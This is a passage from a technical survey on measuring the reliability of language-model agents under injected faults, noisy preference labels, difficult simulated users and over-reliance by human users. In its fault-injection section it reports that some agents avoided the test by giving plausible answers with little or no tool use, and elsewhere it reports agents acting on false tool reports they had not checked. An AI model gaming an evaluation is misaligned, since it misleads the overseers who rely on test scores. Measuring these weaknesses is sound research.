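Studies of DPO agree that flipped preference labels make the trained model worse. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), the share of pairs that the trained model ranked correctly fell from 63.6% with no labels flipped to 55.2% with 40% flipped. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used another reward model to compare answers from models trained on flipped and unflipped labels. The model trained on flipped labels scored 45.9 at 10% flips and 34.5 at 30%, where 50 means equal quality. Automatic judges can miss the same errors as the model they judge, but in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), three people who compared 100 pairs of answers gave a win rate of 62.6%, close to GPT-5's 62.0%.

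The percentages are not directly comparable, because some studies randomise labels instead of flipping them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model still scored 0.757 on a standard test when 50% of its labels were random, compared with 0.804 at 25%. A random label is right half the time, so randomising 50% of the labels flips about 25% of them. Wu's 50% flips are equivalent to randomising every label, and at that level this model scored 0.532, close to chance.

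Real raters don't make mistakes at random, and they presumably err most often on close calls. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward signal almost disappeared, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Tests that flip pairs at random may therefore be too lenient.

Wu also tested whether raters would notice a swap. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and then justified their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and the raters raised no objection in 91% of them. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, so raters had to rely on memory. The result shows that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to catch recording mistakes, but not that their original choices were wrong.

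Existing datasets already contain many doubtful labels, so a baseline with no injected flips is not fault-free. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that a model disagreed with, which made up 25% of one public dataset and 20% of another. Training on the changed labels raised the win rate over the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7% for the first dataset and from 59.4% to 60.2% for the second.

If the tester knows the flip rate, a correction is possible. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) replaces the usual loss L, the penalty that training tries to reduce, with

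((1 − ε) × L(chosen beats rejected) − ε × L(rejected beats chosen)) / (1 − 2ε).

This equals the loss on the clean labels when averaged over random flips. But nobody knows ε exactly outside an experiment, and as ε nears 50% the denominator approaches zero, which magnifies chance fluctuations. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* instead gives suspicious pairs less weight. At every flip rate, its models beat those trained on the unflipped labels, so the method must do more than undo the injected faults. It may also reduce the influence of mistakes already in the data.

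### Users who ramble, rush and leave things out

Benchmarks for agents often use a language model to play the customer, and these simulated customers tend to be patient and clear. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built four more difficult kinds:

- One asks for things the agent can't do, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat selection.
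- One chats about other subjects and complains if the agent ignores them.
- One gets angry after delays or refusals and stays cynical for the rest of the conversation.
- One sends fragments such as "Book train, 2" or breaks off in mid-sentence.

The study tested five models on 89 travel-booking tasks and 157 airline and shop tasks, running each task four times. A run succeeded only if the final database matched the correct one exactly. Difficult users lowered the success rate considerably. Impossible requests hurt all five models. Both impossible requests and fragmented messages led to poor tool use, while chatter and anger disrupted the conversation.

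A simulated user has to be difficult without making the task impossible, so a second program tracked what the user had said, and the researchers repeated any conversation in which the agent never received some essential information. This makes the comparison with cooperative users fair, but it leaves out customers who permanently forget a detail, give a wrong date or hang up. The researchers also dropped eight tasks in which the right solution was to transfer the customer to a person, because agents overused that option with difficult users. In the remaining tasks a transfer counts as a failure, although a real company might prefer it to a wrong booking.

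When a test injects wrong or changing instructions, its designer must also define what counts as correct. If a customer asks for 12 May and later says 21 May, the agent should book 21 May. If the customer says 12 May but means 21 May and never corrects it, the agent can't know, so a fair test can check at most that the agent repeats the date before booking.

### What reduces over-reliance

The remedies with measured effects all had different participants and scores, so the sizes in this table are not directly comparable.

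| Remedy | Effect when advice was wrong or partly wrong |
|---|---|
| Image-based explanations (Jabbour and colleagues) | Accuracy 2.3 points higher (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2) |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Reasoning score 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) |
| Correct answer after every decision | People followed an always-wrong adviser 21% of the time, compared with 48% |

The traffic light comes from a trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). All 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured light based on ratings by three other language models. The trial can't separate the effects of these two cues. The light is also AI advice, and a green light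 might make a wrong answer more convincing, as supportive-looking citations seemed to do in Chanda's study.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of feedback. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants couldn't tell the two apart. The questions were hard, and people answered only 47% correctly on average in a preliminary test where guessing would give 50%. People who know more about the subject might do better.

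Doctors may not learn the right diagnosis until weeks later, if ever. With planted errors, the tester knows the answer and can reveal it at once, as TIP does. A warning takes even less effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment in which 175 students classified invented tissue samples, concludes that warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

### Consent, deception and the law

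These tests involve some deception, because participants who know which advice is wrong are no longer useful to the study. Jones and colleagues stated in the consent form that the study required deception and promised a full explanation afterwards. Such a notice respects the participants but may also put them on guard, which would make over-reliance look rarer than it is. Invented patients could make it look more common, since doctors may check advice less carefully when nothing is at stake.

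Patient safety sets a firmer limit, because a wrong diagnosis planted in a working hospital could harm someone before the experimenter stepped in. Both trials with ChatGPT used written cases, and the mammography experiments used old images. Airports can show screeners fictional weapons because the system reveals each one within seconds and the screener looks again. Without such immediate correction, testers have to use simulated cases or study mistakes the AI makes on its own.

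Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Providers must enable these overseers to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. The Act originally set these rules to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone this to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that sort job applications, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

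The article sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that an overseer must catch. Awareness alone may not achieve much. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, yet the wrong recommendations still lowered their scores.

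## How resilience under injected faults is measured

In early bit-flip studies, researchers often needed only to count the faults that changed a classifier's answer. An agent or a service with several components, however, keeps running after a fault. It may detect the fault and recover, or it may return wrong answers for days. Newer tests measure these outcomes separately.

In this table, P₀ is a system's score without faults and P₁ its score with faults.

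| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| SDC rate | Silently corrupted outputs / injected faults |
| Performance loss | P₀ − P₁, in percentage points |
| Share of performance retained | P₁ / P₀ |
| Detection rate | Detected faults / faults that took effect |
| Recovery rate | Successful recoveries / detected faults |
| Time to detection | Time of the first alarm − time of the injection |
| Time to recovery | Time of restored service − time of the injection |
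| Cascade depth | Number of components that the failure reaches |
| Share of requests affected | Affected requests / all requests under way |

### What the formulas leave open

For a classifier, a changed label counts as corruption. Many systems output a number instead, so the tester has to decide how large a change counts. Chen and colleagues used TensorFI to inject faults into a network that steers a car, with thresholds of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees. A fault that shifts the steering angle by 40 degrees counts as corruption under the first two thresholds but not the other two.

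The recovery rate, which Babu and Agrawal define the same way, can mislead because it covers only detected faults. A system that misses the difficult faults can therefore have an excellent recovery rate, even if every missed fault leads to a wrong answer. If the system detected those faults but couldn't repair them, its recovery rate would be lower, even if it stopped with an error message instead of giving a wrong answer.

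| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Detected faults | 50 | 90 |
| Successful recoveries | 45 | 72 |
| Recovery rate | 90% | 80% |
| Detection rate × recovery rate | 45% | 72% |
| Silent failure rate | 53% | 12% |

System X has the better recovery rate but handles far fewer faults. The product in the fourth row is close to the coverage that Arlat's team measured on Delta-4. The last row uses Babu and Agrawal's definition, which divides undetected wrong outputs by all completed outputs. System X completes 95 tasks, 50 of them wrongly, and system Y completes 82, 10 of them wrongly.

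The recovery rates in Gupta's ReliabilityBench have the same limitation, because they count only explicit errors and leave out incomplete or altered replies.

Detection can mean raising an alarm, naming the type of fault or finding its location. Zhang and colleagues score type and location separately in AgentChaosBench, and a monitor can do well on one and badly on the other.

Average times can also mislead. Suppose a monitor detects seven of ten faults after one minute each and misses the other three throughout a one-hour test. The average time to detection is one minute if the tester ignores the missed faults, and at least 18.7 minutes if each counts as an hour. Some engineers also start the recovery clock at the alarm instead of at the injection, so a slow monitor doesn't increase the measured recovery time.

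Time and spread together determine how many users a fault affects:

affected requests ≈ requests per hour × share affected × hours until recovery.

The averages in *Compound AI System Reliability* show how much a failure's duration matters. At 1,000 requests an hour, a 12-minute crash affects 156 requests if it reaches 78% of them (the share without isolation between components). A silent failure that lasts 4.2 days affects about 28,000, even if it reaches only 28% (the share with isolation).

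None of the nine measures covers the drawbacks of the safeguards. In the same study, quality checks between components added a median of 120 milliseconds to each request, and giving each component separate resources raised peak memory use by 18%. A circuit breaker added less than two milliseconds in normal operation, but after cutting off a component it supplied fallback answers for 30 seconds.

### When the measures disagree

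Suppose system A solves 90% of its tasks without faults and 72% with them, while system B solves 60% and 51%.

| | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without faults | 90% | 60% | A |
| Score with faults | 72% | 51% | A |
| Performance loss | 18 points | 9 points | B |
| Share retained | 80% | 85% | B |
| Increase in failures | 2.8 times | 1.2 times | B |

System B retains more of its performance, but A solves 21 more tasks per hundred when faults occur. If a share *q* of all tasks meets faults, A solves 90 − 18q percent of the total and B solves 60 − 9q percent. A solves more tasks for every *q* between 0 and 1, so a buyer who wants the most tasks solved should choose A.

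The loss and the retained share are more useful to the engineers who maintain the systems. Better fault handling could recover up to 18 points for A but only 9 for B, whose larger problem is the 40% of tasks it fails without injected faults. The retained share becomes unstable when the original score is low. In a test of 100 tasks, a system that falls from 4% to 3% has lost a quarter of its performance by failing one more task.

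When Iannillo and colleagues compared two models with broken tools, the result depended on how they treated unfinished runs. The larger model finished fewer runs (91.1% compared with 95.6%), but its finished answers scored higher (3.68 out of 10 compared with 3.26). Counting unfinished runs as zero narrows its lead, to about 3.35 compared with 3.12. Leaving out unfinished runs reduces the overall drop from 60% to 57%.

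The same study shows that an agent can get credit while avoiding the test. In 6% of the runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer with little or no support from its tools. When the researchers credited only answers with some appropriate tool use, the measured drop in task fulfilment grew from 58% to 63%.

### Exposure to faults

A long task gives faults more chances to occur than a short one. If each tool call fails independently with probability *p*, a task with *n* calls meets at least one fault with probability

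1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each call independently has a fault injected with probability p = 0.1, the chance of at least one fault in a ten-call run is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The chance is 27% with three calls and 88% with 20.

Two agents that handle each fault equally well can get different task scores if one makes more calls. Suppose each call has a 10% chance of a fault, both agents recover from 80% of faults, and any fault they don't recover from ruins the task. Each call then ruins the task with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. An agent that needs three calls completes 0.98^3, or 94%, of its tasks, and one that needs ten completes 0.98^10, or 82%. The task score correctly shows that the shorter route is safer in this environment, but it doesn't show that the first agent is better at handling a broken tool, since both agents would have the same score per call.

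This problem affected the experiments by Iannillo and colleagues, where agents with the benchmark's own planning loop received an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for OpenAI's framework. Dividing the loss by the number of faults would not fully correct for this difference, because most of the faults were permanent. An agent that kept calling a broken tool received another fault each time, so the count partly depends on how the agent responded.

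Chen and colleagues had the same problem with networks. When every operation had a fixed probability of a fault, four networks had much higher SDC rates than the others, mainly because they had many more operations. These rates therefore depend on a network's size as well as how well it tolerates each fault.

At the other extreme, some runs receive no fault at all. If a share *e* of runs meets a fault, the average loss is

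e × (loss in runs with a fault) + (1 − e) × (loss in runs without one).

In the MCP-Injector tests, scores fell by 60% over all runs and by 67% in the 87.8% of runs that encountered a fault. Including the fault-free runs in the average roughly accounts for the difference. If those runs had lost nothing and all runs had started from the same score, the average drop would have been 0.878 × 67%, or 59%.

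Reporting only the runs with a fault is also a problem because those runs are not a random sample. They tend to involve more tool calls, and they exclude runs in which the agent answers from memory. A report should therefore give the results for all runs and for runs with a fault, along with the number of runs in each group.

### How many injections are enough

An estimated failure rate varies by chance from one set of injections to the next. If the true rate is *p*, the estimate from *n* independent injections has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Setting this distance equal to the desired margin *m* and solving for *n* gives

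n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

The required number of injections is largest when the proportion being estimated, p, is 0.5, because p(1 − p) then reaches its maximum of 0.25. In that case, a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0001 = 9,604 injections. Halving the margin quadruples that number. Shah's team used the same formula to get a sample size of 385 bug reports for a margin of five percentage points.

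For rare failures, the worst-case assumption is too pessimistic and a margin of one percentage point is too wide. If the true rate is about 1%, the formula gives a sample size of only 380 injections, but an estimate of 1% ± 1 point is nearly useless. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points takes about 38,000 injections.

*Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) compared several margins of error at 99% confidence. The researchers tested a network whose weights have only two possible values, running on a programmable chip with about 1.9 million possible faults in its configuration memory. They concluded that about 16,000 injections, with a margin of one percentage point, gave results as trustworthy as 194,000 injections with a margin of 0.3 points. They did not trust the results with a margin of five points.

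Testers can reduce the number of injections needed by dividing the faults into groups. Suppose 90% of possible bit flips are harmless and the other 10% cause a failure half the time, for an overall failure rate of 5%. Most of the flips in a random sample would be harmless. If the tester knows the groups in advance and concentrates on the dangerous one, the same precision takes one-nineteenth as many injections, plus a few to check that the other group is harmless.

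Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, use this principle for networks with 32-bit numbers. As the earlier arithmetic with a weight of 0.5 showed, the effect of flipping a given bit depends on the number that contains it. TreeFI sorts the numbers in each layer into ranges where a flip has a similar effect, and estimates a risk *r* for each range from the size of the change, without running the network. It then gives each range a number of injections proportional to

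W × √(r(1 − r)),

where W is the share of numbers that fall in the range. Common ranges with uncertain outcomes get the most injections. This reduced the number of injections by up to 72.1 times compared with an earlier statistical method. The average reduction was 44.9 times for faults in intermediate values and 11.2 times for faults in weights. On one small network, the team could check its estimates against a test of every possible fault in the intermediate values, and they were more accurate than those of the earlier methods. The method covers only single bit flips.

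### Why repeated injections count for less

The figure of 9,604 holds only if the injections are independent. Chen and colleagues injected 10,000 faults per configuration but used only ten inputs. Many different faults may cause the network to misclassify an image that it barely classifies correctly, while almost none change its answer for a clear image. More injections with the same ten images give a precise result for those images but reveal little about others.

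The usual correction divides the number of injections by a factor that depends on the group size *g* and on the correlation ρ between results from the same input:

effective n = n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ).

| Correlation within an input | Effective number of injections | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | ±1.0 points |
| 0.01 | 910 | ±3.2 points |
| 0.05 | 196 | ±7.0 points |
| 1 | 10 | ±31 points |

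These correlations are illustrative, not estimates for TensorFI. They show that even a weak correlation matters when each input receives 1,000 faults. Injecting one fault into each of 10,000 different inputs would avoid the problem.

Tests of agents have the same weakness, with smaller numbers. Gupta ran 480 episodes per model, but they all came from 20 tasks. A comparison of two systems on the same tasks and faults is more precise than either score alone, because a difficult task lowers both scores, but it may still not hold for other tasks.

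### Repetition, wording and faults in one measure

An agent that books the right flight on one attempt may fail on the next, or fail when the customer phrases the request differently. ReliabilityBench combines both problems with tool faults in what Gupta calls a reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of the probability that all *k* runs succeed.

Here ε is how strongly the test alters the wording of the task, and λ is the intensity of tool faults. At ε = 0.1, the test swaps synonyms, changes date formats and reorders conditions. At ε = 0.2, it also rephrases the request and adds irrelevant details and corrections.

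Requiring success in all *k* runs of a task distinguishes agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of its tasks, and another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each run. Both succeed in 50% of single runs. With *k* = 2, the first still scores 50% but the second scores 25%, and with *k* = 8 the second scores 0.4%. A company can safely use the first agent for the tasks it is known to solve, but the second could fail on any task.

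Gupta measured six points on this surface, with k = 2, three levels of wording and fault levels of 0 and 0.2. The published score for Gemini 2.0 Flash falls from 96.88% under ideal conditions to 84.0% when the strongest wording changes are combined with tool faults. The first figure can't be the exact score for one point, because each point had 80 runs and 96.88% of 80 is 77.5. It does match 155 successes in the 160 runs with unaltered wording, counting both fault levels. If so, the score under ideal conditions was probably higher, and the true drop larger than 13 points.

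The benchmark also defines a single number, the volume under the surface, by adding up R over all values of *k*, ε and λ. Both ε and λ run from 0 to 1 in this definition, but the experiments went no higher than 0.2. The published volumes of 0.900 for the simple agent and 0.875 for the reflecting one are presumably averages over the measured points. They don't cover more severe conditions, where the reflecting agent could score higher.

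The paper's critical threshold, the point where R drops below an acceptable level such as 90%, is more useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent. A company could compare the fault intensity at that point with its own tools' records. The wording level is harder to use this way because ε is a sum of weights the tester chose, and service logs don't record customers' phrasing on that scale.

### Twelve metrics for agents

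*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats fault tolerance as one of twelve metrics in four groups. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
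| | Order of actions | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's sequence into another's, divided by the longer length |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of costs divided by their mean |
| Robustness | Faults | P₁ / P₀, with a maximum of 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Wording | The same ratio with rephrased instructions |
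| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation in each offending task |

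An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1 for outcome consistency, and so does an agent that fails all five. Three successes in five runs score 0.04. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it would score 0.2 on average, because some tasks would look consistent by chance.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model five times on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline service tasks from τ-bench. They left out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because those contained mistakes. This particularly improved the calibration scores, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

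Overall reliability rose only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Models often failed tasks they had solved in another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail. They also broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, where wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

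Most models scored close to the maximum for fault tolerance, in contrast to the severe losses in the MCP-Injector tests. This is probably partly because the injector was mild. Its nominal fault rate was 20% per call, but in the published pseudocode the injector retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. A task with ten calls then has a 19% chance of at least one visible error, compared with 89% at the nominal rate. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that current models cope well with broken tools.

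### For and against a single score

Rabanser and colleagues also calculate an overall score, the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. A single score makes it easy to follow progress across many models and to notice when an update has made an agent worse. Anyone choosing between two agents must weigh the separate results somehow, and a published formula at least makes the weights visible.

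But the weights are hard to justify. In this average, a gain in the consistency of costs can offset a loss in tolerance of faults, although a hospital and a video-game company would value the two very differently. The parts of the average also depend more on accuracy than the paper suggests. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and always states 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.91, while an equally well-calibrated agent that succeeds on 50% and always states 50% confidence scores only 0.75.

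An agent that refuses every task and reports zero confidence is useless, but it gets a perfect 1 for outcome consistency, calibration and the Brier score. Its robustness ratio would be 0/0 because it completes no tasks, and reporting accuracy as well would show this.

The researchers leave safety out of the average because good results elsewhere could hide a rare catastrophe. They calculate it separately as

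1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity).

This score can also be the same for rare, severe violations and more frequent, minor ones. An agent that causes a violation of the highest severity (weight 1) in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that causes a minor violation (weight 0.25) in 4% of tasks gets the same score, since 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99.

An average over fault types can also hide large differences between them. *AgentCheck* tested five agent configurations with twelve types of fault, ten times each. On average, they passed 92% of the tests with failed tool calls but only 48% of those with bad data. GPT-4.1 mini passed 74% of its tests overall (89 of 120), but it passed 39 of 40 with failed calls and only 15 of 40 with bad data. The average also depends on the choice of tasks. In the MCP-Injector tests, scores fell by 97% on a task that needed live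 data about games and by 19% on a task that converted units.

A single number is easier to defend when it describes one particular service. If fault type *i* occurs f times a month, the system handles a share h of these faults, and each unhandled one costs c, the expected monthly loss is

Σ f × (1 − h) × c.

The weights then come from the service's records and costs. Fault injection supplies only h, and for rare faults f may be little more than a guess. A company that can't estimate f or c can instead set a minimum score for each type of fault. With a minimum of 60% for each type, GPT-4.1 mini would fail on bad data despite its overall score of 74%.

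## What a fault-injection result can and cannot show

A fault-injection test measures what share of the injected faults the system handled. Using that share to predict losses in operation assumes that the system would handle real faults equally well. The prediction can fail because the injected faults are unlike real ones, because the test did not measure what the tester thinks it did, or because the deployed system differs from the one tested.

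### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

| Source of the faults | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | The tester controls every detail | The tester may have the wrong idea of what goes wrong |
| Mined from failure records, like MCP-Injector's | Faults of this kind have really happened | The records leave out faults that nobody noticed or reported |
| Physically produced, for example by radiation | Nature chooses the place and the pattern | The tester usually sees only the final effect, and only hardware faults arise this way |

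Injected software faults are often too easy to detect. Natella and Cotroneo (2013), in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, ran more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems. The systems' regression tests, which programmers rerun after every change, consistently caught up to 72% of the injected faults. Bugs in released software have escaped such tests, so a safeguard that handles the easily detected faults may still miss these bugs. The share of easily detected faults depends on the system and the criteria used. Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2010), in *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*, used the same injection technique on a database program and judged that testing would realistically catch only 15% of the faults.

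Mined faults avoid this problem but are hard to reproduce. Ahmed and colleagues cite two attempts to reproduce deep-learning bugs. Morovati and colleagues (2023) succeeded with about 3% of the relevant reports on GitHub and Stack Overflow, and Jahangirova and colleagues (2024) with 52% of the faults in curated collections. The 86 real faults that Ahmed's team compared with mutants therefore come from a small and possibly unusual minority.

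### Simulated hardware faults against a neutron beam

Neutrons from cosmic rays flip bits in ordinary computers, but too rarely for an experiment. Researchers therefore place a working chip in a neutron beam at least a hundred million times as intense as natural radiation, and count the wrong outputs and crashes. They divide this count by the number of neutrons to get a failure rate that they can scale down to normal conditions.

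Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, compared such measurements with predictions from simulated faults. They used 15 programs, including two object detectors, on two generations of GPU. Their 1,224 hours of beam time represent more than 13 million years of natural exposure. Leaving out a correction for how heavily each program uses the chip, the prediction was

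failure rate = Σ (fault rate of a part) × (share of faults injected there that cause a failure).

Most of the 38 predictions for silent errors were within a factor of five of the measured rate, and 25 of the 38 were too low. Measured crash rates were on average 60 to 46,700 times the predicted rates, depending on the chip and whether its error-correcting memory was active. Many crashes seem to start in schedulers and other control circuits that software injectors cannot reach. *Soft Error Effects on Arm Microprocessors* (Bodmann, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in two Arm processors, where simulation estimated silent errors accurately but gave only a lower bound for crashes.

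Even the good agreement on silent errors depended partly on beam measurements, from which the team took the fault rate of each part. Injection supplied only the second factor in the formula, just as it supplied coverage but not the fault rate for Delta-4.

Simulated faults can also be too mild. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) compared simulated faults with the effects of a neutron beam on the YOLOv3 object detector. Single bit flips understated the rate of errors that changed which objects it recognised, by a factor of 3.5 with 16-bit numbers and 8.7 with 32-bit numbers. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 parallel threads, and one neutron that hits the scheduler can corrupt a whole group. When the researchers added random values and faults that affect all 32 threads, the simulated error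 rate came close to the rate in the beam. They injected these faults only into video frames that had already produced serious errors in the beam, so the match might be worse on ordinary frames.

Neutrons cause transient faults, whereas the faulty servers in the training study by Ma and colleagues had lasting defects. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU. The simulations took over three million simulator hours and produced about 600 million corrupted values.

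| Corrupted value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.7% |
| Another ordinary but wrong number | 48.3% |
| Infinity or "not a number" | 1.0% |

In this study, fewer than 40% of the ordinary wrong values differed from the correct value by a single bit, and exponent bits flipped less often than fraction bits. Most of the bit-flip experiments with language models injected single flips, and flips in the top exponent bit did the worst damage. For permanent defects, such experiments probably overstate the share of huge values and understate the share of zeros and of errors in many bits at once. A safeguard that checks only for infinity and "not a number" would miss 99% of the study's corrupted values.

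The percentages count values, not defects, so one control-logic defect that wipes out half of a processor block's output affects them far more than a defect that spoils a few products. The zeros also depend on the set-up, because the output memory initially held zeros and a skipped calculation left them in place. In a real program, a skipped calculation might leave an old result there, which would be harder to spot.

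Bodmann and colleagues estimate that a software injection study takes hours, while simulating a processor's full circuit design takes years. A practical compromise is to learn the fault pattern from physical tests and then inject that pattern in software. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* describes such a study of 12 image models, which used over 70 hours of beam time and over 600 hours of software simulation. The resulting safeguard corrected 90.7% of critical failures and added as little as 5.61% to the running time.

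### What the agent had seen before it used a false value

A test can use a realistic fault and still support the wrong conclusion. In the airline test at the beginning, agents adopted a false "success" report in 101 of 141 runs. It is tempting to conclude that they ignored the evidence against it, but an agent can ignore evidence only if it has some. He and colleagues built SSCBench to find out what each agent had seen, and when. They define four moments in a run:

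- *T_F*: the false report reaches the agent.
- *T_E*: enough contrary evidence to refute the report has become visible to the agent, for instance because it has looked up the unchanged reservation.
- *T_S*: the agent first uses the fact in question, rightly or wrongly, in a message, a tool call or a handoff.
- *T_U*: the agent first treats the false value as true.

Evidence is timely if T_E comes before T_S. The definition uses T_S rather than T_U because an agent that resists the false value never reaches T_U, so using T_U would leave out every success. In the airline test, T_S and T_U coincided in all 101 runs where the agent adopted the false value, so the choice made no difference.

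Evidence against the false report must come from a source at least as authoritative as the report, concern the same booking and change, and be unaltered by the injected fault. It must also be enough for the agent to recognise the contradiction without inside knowledge. The researchers admitted a test case only after showing that an agent could obtain such evidence in time with its normal tools. They found 30 cases for each of four faults and ran five models, making 1,191 runs with faults. The 141 runs are the first attempts with the falsely acknowledged update. The table combines the published results for the five models.

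| When the unchanged reservation became visible | Runs | Runs with adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first use | 57 | 17 |
| After the first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Only the 17 runs in the first row support the claim that an agent went against evidence it had already seen. That is 30% of the runs with timely evidence, compared with an overall adoption rate of 72%. In the other 84 runs, the agent acted on a report it had not checked. This is also a weakness, and the remedy is a rule requiring the agent to read the record back, but that rule would not help an agent that sees the evidence and carries on regardless.

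Two models with the same score could have different problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the false report in every run. DeepSeek never looked at the reservation again, while GPT-5.6 Terra usually rechecked it after using the report. GPT-5.6 Luna checked the reservation first in all 29 of its runs and adopted the report once.

The interface also had a large effect. It normally included a reminder to read the reservation back, and the researchers repeated 115 runs without it.

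| | With the reminder | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the reservation back | 61 of 115 | 18 of 115 |
| Evidence arrived before the first use | 54 of 115 | 0 of 115 |
| Agent adopted the false report | 76 of 115 | 115 of 115 |

The models and the fault were the same in both columns, so an adoption rate describes an agent together with its tools and instructions. A company whose booking tool has no such reminder should expect worse results than the headline figure.

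Agents choose whether to check first, so the models that check may also be more careful in other ways. Another paired test gives better evidence that seeing the truth matters. When the researchers changed the stored reservation to agree with the false report, adoption rose from 47 of the 56 runs to all 56.

The agents missed some of the other faults even when they had the evidence in time. In one, the tool returned a flight booking with the return date changed to fall before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same reply, yet the agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs. This is much stronger evidence that agents overlook contradictions than the 101 airline runs provide.

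The first mistake is also a poor predictor of how a run ends. Of the 17 agents that had seen the evidence beforehand, 14 still stood by the false report at the end. Of the 27 that saw it afterwards, 26 had dropped the report by the end. A test that scored only the final position would count those 26 as recoveries, although they had already acted on the report. He et al. therefore distinguish between preventing a mistake, revising it later and repairing its effects, but their data cover only the first two.

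Identifying these moments takes careful reading. Three people independently reviewed 120 runs, and a fourth settled their disagreements. One of the best automated methods, adapted from a diagnostic tool called AgentRx, found 82% of the adoptions but located the first mistaken use exactly in only 45 of 88 runs. It also reported adoption in 16 of 30 runs where the agent had not adopted the fault. In runs where contrary evidence never appeared, it found only 9% of the adoptions, presumably because nothing in the record looked wrong. A benchmark that relied on this method would therefore miss most cases in which an agent never checked.

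### Combinations, updates and unlisted faults

Most tests inject one fault at a time, while real failures often have several causes. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), a tester could reproduce many composite training bugs by applying DeepCrime repeatedly, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 23 faults in *Compound AI System Reliability* form 253 pairs and 1,771 groups of three. At 100 runs each, the pairs alone would take 25,300 runs. Testing every combination is rarely practical, so testers need a reason to choose some, such as a shared cause. For example, they might pair a coolant leak with an overheating chip.

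A result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. In the 2021 GPU study, two injection tools gave failure probabilities that differed by 18% on average for programs on the same chip, and by a factor of 2.6 for one program. The researchers suspect that different compiler versions, which translate the same program into different instructions, caused much of the gap. Switching language models can make a larger difference. In the airline test, DeepSeek's smaller Flash model saw the true reservation before using the report in 25 of 30 runs, while the larger V4 Pro did so in none. A team that switched from one to the other could not rely on its old results.

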